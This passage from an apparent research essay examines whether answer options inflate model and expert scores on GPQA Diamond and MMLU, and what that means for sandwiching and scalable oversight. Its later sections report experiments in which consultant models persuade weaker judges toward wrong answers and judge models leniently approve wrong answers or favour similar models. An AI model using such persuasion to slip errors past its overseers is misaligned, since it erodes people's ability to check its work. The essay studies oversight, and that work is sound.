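To check the effect of reformatting more directly, the researchers restored the options to the 203 converted questions and retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Without extra reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored below 10% in the open-ended format and about 20% with options, which is the chance level, so guessing accounts for essentially the whole gap in this setting.

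The comparison with students has other weaknesses. Students had 100 minutes for the whole exam, but the models had no such limit in the main tests. The questions are also public, so models may have seen them in training. Park and colleagues found no drop in GPT-5's accuracy on the November 2024 exam, which was held about two months after the model's training data ended, but this check covers only one year's exam.

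### From students to specialists

The medical and Korean results can both be right. A medical question often depends on remembering a diagnosis or a drug, which an option can prompt. Many of the Korean questions require a calculation, and a reasoning model that can complete it hardly needs the options. Graduate physics questions may resemble the Korean ones, but a specialist who can't finish a derivation could still use the options to check its units or limiting cases.

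The test-takers in these studies also differ from expert overseers. Mee and colleagues tested medical students. The Korean cohorts included both weak and strong students, and outscoring the average school-leaver is far easier than outscoring a mathematician. Newble and colleagues tested practising doctors, but on material that an intern should know.

Mee and colleagues' design would work for specialists too. Researchers could randomly assign each GPQA question to one format for each specialist, give models both versions in separate conversations, and have graders mark all the open-ended replies without knowing who wrote them. Specialists' published accuracy on GPQA with options is about 65%. Detecting a ten-point drop from that with 80% probability would take roughly 370 independent answers in each format. Multiple answers from the same specialist would carry less information, so the study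 would probably need more.

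## Whether models exceed the experts who would oversee them

To claim that a model has overtaken human experts is to compare its accuracy with theirs, and removing the answer options may lower one more than the other. Whether a sandwiching experiment is possible depends on the same comparison.

### From health advice to exam questions

The idea of sandwiching comes from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), whose main example was health advice. GPT-3 had trained on a great deal of writing about illness and could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated a random internet user. Cotra suggested finding tasks at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, and looking for ways to help the first group match the judgments of the second.

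She wanted what she called fuzzy tasks, whose results no simple program can score. Go was a poor choice because a program can determine who won. A multiple-choice exam is more like Go than like health advice because a program can mark it against an answer key.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used multiple choice as a deliberate simplification, with published answer keys in place of experts. They hired people to answer 100 questions from either MMLU or QuALITY, whose questions are about stories of roughly 5,000 words. The QuALITY group had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Participants first answered with help from a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant, which received the question and options only if they typed them in. They then answered a different 100 questions alone.

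| | MMLU (%) | QuALITY (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, individual average | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| People alone, combined vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model, individual average | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, which is the result oversight researchers hope for. But on MMLU the model was only 8.4 points ahead of the average participant, and the lead disappeared when the researchers combined the participants' votes. If the options helped the model at least 9 points more than they helped people, the model would have scored below the average participant on an open-ended version. The upper limit is also uncertain, because Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the 90% for experts rather than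 measuring it.

Whether people or the model scored higher also depended on who took part. Each task originally had five participants, one of whom far outscored the other four without help. These two top scorers, with 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, also beat the model. Bowman and colleagues left them out of the results because the experiment required people who lacked something the model could supply.

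### What experts score on GPQA

Rein and colleagues intended GPQA for experiments of this kind. Experts scored 65% on it, and skilled non-experts scored 34%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the experts had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field, and the non-experts spent more than half an hour per question on average with unrestricted web access. The experts' score rises to 74% after discounting what labindex calls clear retrospective mistakes.

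These figures describe the full benchmark, not the Diamond subset, but Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* attributes the 65% and 34% to Diamond. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a question entered the subset only if the experts who checked it answered correctly and no more than one of three non-experts did. If that rule was applied, non-experts can't have scored above 33.3% on Diamond, so the 34% figure can't be right for it.

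Two other figures for expert accuracy on Diamond are about 81% and about 70%. The first, which labindex gives as 81.3%, comes from the experts who checked the questions. Their answers also helped decide which questions entered Diamond, so the figure is partly circular.

A simplified example shows how such selection raises a score. Suppose that experts have an 80% chance of correctly answering each question in one half of a set and a 50% chance in the other half, for an average of 65%. If two experts try every question, both will be right on 64% of the easier half and 25% of the harder half. If only those questions are kept, nearly three quarters of them come from the easier half, and a new expert would score about 72%. This rise from 65% is real, because the remaining questions are easier for experts. The two original experts score 100% on the same questions, but their extra 28 points are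 an artefact of removing every question that either of them got wrong.

Under the rule as Vals AI states it, the experts who checked Diamond should also have scored 100%. They averaged 81.3%, so Rein and colleagues must have kept some questions that an expert got wrong, perhaps because the expert later understood the mistake. With two experts per question, one wrong answer on about 37% of the questions would produce that average. The selection was therefore looser than in the example, but it still favoured questions that these particular experts had answered correctly.

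The 70% figure comes from OpenAI, which recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions in 2024. *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, a news article reposted by Human Progress, gives their score as just under 70%. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) again uses 70% as the expert baseline, but for GPQA as a whole.

The experts OpenAI recruited had no part in choosing the questions, so their score is a better guide to how other experts would do. The score could still be too low. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how long the experts had, how many took part, or whether each answered only questions in their own field. A chemist answering questions about quantum mechanics would lower the average.

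The choice of baseline changes the apparent lead by 11 points, and published comparisons don't always make clear which one they use. One labindex page lists experts at 65% and the best models at 94.3%, but gives the models' lead as 24 points, which fits the 70% baseline.

### OpenAI's claim about o1

OpenAI recruited its own experts to compare them with o1, an early reasoning model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) reported that o1 was the first model to surpass them on GPQA Diamond. The model scored 77.3% with one attempt per question and 78.0% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. OpenAI added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve.

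Even with the options, o1's lead over OpenAI's experts was uncertain. The model still scored below the 81% achieved by the experts who checked the questions. Its single-attempt scores also varied widely by subject, with 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. Without experts' scores for each subject, we can't tell whether o1 was ahead of the chemists. Vals AI later measured o1 at 73.2%, which would reduce its lead over OpenAI's experts to about 3 points, roughly the standard error for a test of this length.

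Developers don't generally seem to exaggerate these scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared the published Diamond scores of eight models released between 2023 and 2025 with scores from its own tests and found no significant differences. The largest gap was 2.8 points. The o1 model was not among the eight.

Scores have risen considerably since then. On Vals AI's list of September 1, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20%. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on Diamond because scores are so close to the maximum. The top scores may already be higher than a model could achieve through sound knowledge of the subjects alone. labindex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions, or about 16 of the 198, may be invalid. The leading model missed only about nine, so if the estimate is right, it must have chosen the keyed answer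 to at least seven questions that had no properly correct answer.

### How large a difference would reverse the lead

Let M and H be the multiple-choice accuracies of the model and the human experts, and let G_M and G_H be their format gaps. Their open-ended accuracies are then M − G_M and H − G_H, and the model's open-ended lead is

(M − G_M) − (H − G_H) = (M − H) − (G_M − G_H)

A model that scores 95% leads experts who score 81% by 14 points, so the experts would score higher on open-ended questions only if the model lost over 14 points more than they did in the switch from multiple choice. Against the 70% baseline, the model would have to lose over 25 points more.

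The table shows how much accuracy the model would have to lose on open-ended questions to erase its lead over the experts, depending on how much accuracy the experts lose.

| Comparison | Lead with options (points) | If experts lose nothing (points) | If experts lose 10 points | If experts lose 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, 77% against 70% | 7 | 7 | 17 | 22 |
| Best 2026 model, 95% against 81% | 14 | 14 | 24 | 29 |
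| Best 2026 model, 95% against 70% | 25 | 25 | 35 | 40 |

The last column uses the 15 points that medical students lost in the experiment by Mee and colleagues. None of the studies described so far measured the format gap for specialists on GPQA, so the columns are based on assumptions.

Random guessing makes a reversal of the model's lead less likely. Under the know-or-guess model, a model that scores 95% with four options knows 93.3% of the answers, experts who score 81% know 74.7%, and experts who score 70% know 60%. Correcting both sides for guessing therefore widens the model's lead from 14 points to about 19, or from 25 to about 33. The correction multiplies the lead by k/(k − 1), where k is the number of options, so by 4/3 with four options. Real experts probably guess at random less often than this assumes, but to the extent that they do guess, multiple-choice scores overstate their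 knowledge more than the model's.

A reversal would therefore require the model to benefit much more than experts from elimination, checking and other uses of the options. Differences of this size do occur on Singh and colleagues' medical questions, where three older models lost 17.1 points more than people did when the options were removed. The same difference on Diamond would reverse o1's lead and even a 95% to 81% lead, but the best 2026 model would still be about 8 points ahead of experts who score 70%.

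The open-ended score that Chandak and colleagues measured, about 60% for the best model in their test, cannot replace this calculation because it is not comparable with the 95% of a 2026 model or the experts' 81%. The 60% comes from 2025 models, which scored lower with options too, and it covers only the 126 questions that two reviewers judged suitable for open-ended answering. The roughly 35-point difference from the 2026 model therefore reflects more than the change of format. The experts answered all 198 questions with options, so part of their apparent lead over the 60% would be their own unmeasured format gap.

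The best open-ended score in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* is 77%, and it is closer in time to the current multiple-choice scores. It is higher than the 70% that OpenAI's experts scored with the options in front of them. The best of those models would therefore beat these experts in the open-ended format too, unless the experts did better without options, which would be unusual. Experts who score 81% with options would stay ahead only if they lost less than 4 points without them, and the medical students lost 15.

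This makes it likely that the best models outscore individual experts on Diamond in either format. Vague stems probably lowered the 77%, which strengthens the conclusion. Training exposure weakens it, because the benchmark appeared in November 2023 and a model that has memorised an answer can use it with or without options. The comparison is also with individuals rather than groups, and in the MMLU experiment by Bowman and colleagues, combining four people's votes raised their accuracy by nearly 9 points.

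### Does an overseer have to produce the answer?

An overseer usually has to decide whether a given answer is right. A defender of multiple choice can argue that this is a form of recognition, so a test with options fairly measures the overseer. The model has to produce its answer, so an open-ended test suits it. On this view, researchers should compare the experts' multiple-choice score with the model's open-ended score.

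This comparison favours the experts because it lowers only the model's score to account for losing the answer options. A model scoring 95% would fall behind experts scoring 81% if its format gap exceeded 14 points, however much the experts would also have lost without the options. If the model's score were the 77% from *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, the experts would be 4 points ahead on the higher baseline and 7 points behind on the lower one.

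But neither score measures exactly what an overseer does. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the overseer of a deployed model often decides whether to accept a single answer, which is verification rather than discrimination. The paper compares this to consultancy, an experimental setup in which one model argues for an answer and responds to a weaker judge's questions. In debate, the usual alternative, two models argue for opposing answers.

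*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both debate and consultancy on nine sets of questions, including MMLU and GPQA. The multiple-choice questions were reduced to two options, the correct answer and a random wrong one. Weaker language models stood in for human judges, and Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as debater or consultant. The judges also answered the questions without hearing any arguments, as in an ordinary two-option test.

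The results give the recognition argument some support. Models that scored higher on standard benchmarks also tended to be better judges, with Gemma 7B at the bottom and Gemini 1.5 Pro at the top. A multiple-choice score therefore gives some indication of how well a model will judge.

A judge's accuracy when answering directly is a less reliable guide to how often it will be right once a model is trying to persuade it. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, the consultant had to argue for the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. On questions with images, Gemini 1.5 Pro was significantly less accurate after questioning a consultant than when it chose between the two options alone. The judge and the kind of choice were the same in both cases, so its direct score overestimated its accuracy as an overseer. However, an honest consultant would not argue for the wrong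 answer half the time, and the researchers accept that this makes consultancy a weak baseline.

They therefore also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On text questions without a source article, its choice was correct 84% of the time, and the judges were about equally likely to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. A judge that always agreed would be right on 84% of the questions but would catch none of the consultant's mistakes. A judge that agreed 90% of the time regardless of the truth would be right on 77% of the questions overall, but on only 10% of those where the consultant was wrong.

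An overseer is needed on the questions that a strong model gets wrong. These questions are also likely to be harder than average, and Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is why judges did worse on them than when a consultant had been assigned a wrong answer. An expert's average score on a benchmark, even if sound, may therefore be a poor guide to her accuracy on these questions.

Judges caught far more of these mistakes in debates, where a second model argued for the other answer, although they did somewhat worse when the first model was right. Hearing a case for the alternative evidently helps, but an overseer who is given a single answer hears no such case and has no list of options to compare it with.

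In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants who worked with a chat assistant had a list of answer options. Several found it useful to ask the assistant about each option separately, as a true-or-false question in a fresh conversation, to check whether its answers were consistent. Participants still sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. On MMLU questions where their combined vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

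### Judges without a list of options

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested model judges on a task closer to verification. They gave 39 models 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Nine judge models then marked the open-ended answers correct or wrong, one at a time, without seeing a reference answer.

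The judges could be very lenient. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model of the same family that scored 41% when given the options. Even if the smaller model was right just as often without options, the judge must have accepted at least about half of its wrong answers. If it did worse without them, as most models do, the judge accepted an even larger share. Some of the accepted answers may have been reasonable replies to vague questions, because the questions had passed only the lenient filter of Myrzakhan and colleagues. But Chandak and colleagues also found that judges without a reference answer mostly err by accepting wrong answers.

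An ordinary multiple-choice test can't detect a judge's tendency to approve wrong answers shown on their own, since a judge with that tendency could still be excellent at finding the best of four answers.

Judges also favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B gave Llama-3.1-70B a lower mark than Qwen2.5-7B, 67% against 71%, although Llama scored 10 points higher on the multiple-choice version. To measure resemblance, Goel and colleagues used the formula

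κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

c_obs is how often two models choose the same option, and c_exp is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would do so. If two models each score 60% on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 on correct options plus 0.4 × 0.4/3 on wrong ones, or about 0.41. If they chose the same option 70% of the time, their κ would be 0.49. The full version of κ uses the probabilities the models assign to each option instead of only their final choices.

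All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and this remained true after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. But they measured accuracy by multiple choice, and models differ in how much accuracy they lose without options. Some of the apparent favouritism could therefore be correct marking of models whose open-ended answers were better than their multiple-choice scores suggested. That is unlikely to explain why Qwen, with 41%, got a higher mark than Llama, with 51%, unless Llama lost far more accuracy than Qwen did.

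The recognition argument therefore seems right to propose open-ended answering for the model, because that is how people use it. A better test for the overseer than the one it proposes would show her single answers from the model she would check, and record separately how often she accepts correct answers and how often she accepts wrong ones. More capable judges appear to be better at telling the two apart. Among the Qwen2.5 judges, the largest model's marks tracked the candidates' accuracy about twice as strongly as the smallest model's did. But Goel and colleagues tested only model judges, so the results may not apply to human experts.

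Working out how far to trust the answers an overseer approves requires both rates. Suppose she accepts 95% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, about the minimum implied by the Qwen example. If the model is right 95% of the time, about 3% of the answers she accepts will be wrong. If it is right 77% of the time, about 14% will be wrong. Someone who took the model's multiple-choice score as its accuracy in use would badly underestimate how many mistakes she accepts.

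### Mistakes that follow from a wrong score

An inflated score can lead researchers to retire a set of questions too early. Vals AI's decision makes sense for ranking models, since its top 25 all score between 90% and 96% when given answer options. But sandwiching requires questions on which experts still outperform the model. If the model's lead over experts came entirely from the answer options, an open-ended version of the same questions could still work for sandwiching, at least until newer models overtook the experts on that version too.

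Replacing such a set takes a lot of expert work. OpenAI's FrontierScience, a collection of science tasks without answer options, needed 42 former olympiad medallists and coaches and 45 scientists to write its questions. By comparison, checking Diamond for open-ended use took two reviewers about 33 hours. GPT-5.2, which had scored 92% on GPQA, scored 77% on FrontierScience's olympiad questions and 25% on its research tasks. These drops don't measure the effect of removing answer options, because the questions are different and OpenAI had discarded some tasks that its own models could solve.

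The other mistake, misjudging whether a model knows more than its overseers, could lead researchers to stop using experts to check the model's work and rely on an indirect method they can't test. Researchers can make the same mistake when comparing a model with non-experts. If the model only seems to know more than the non-experts supervising it, their failure to improve with its help doesn't show that the supervision method is bad, because the model may have had little to teach them.

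Open-ended scores that are too low cause the reverse problem. Vague question stems and strict grading could make a model look weaker than the experts when it is stronger. Researchers would then treat the experts' verdicts as the truth and sometimes record the model's correct answer as a mistake when an expert disagreed with it.
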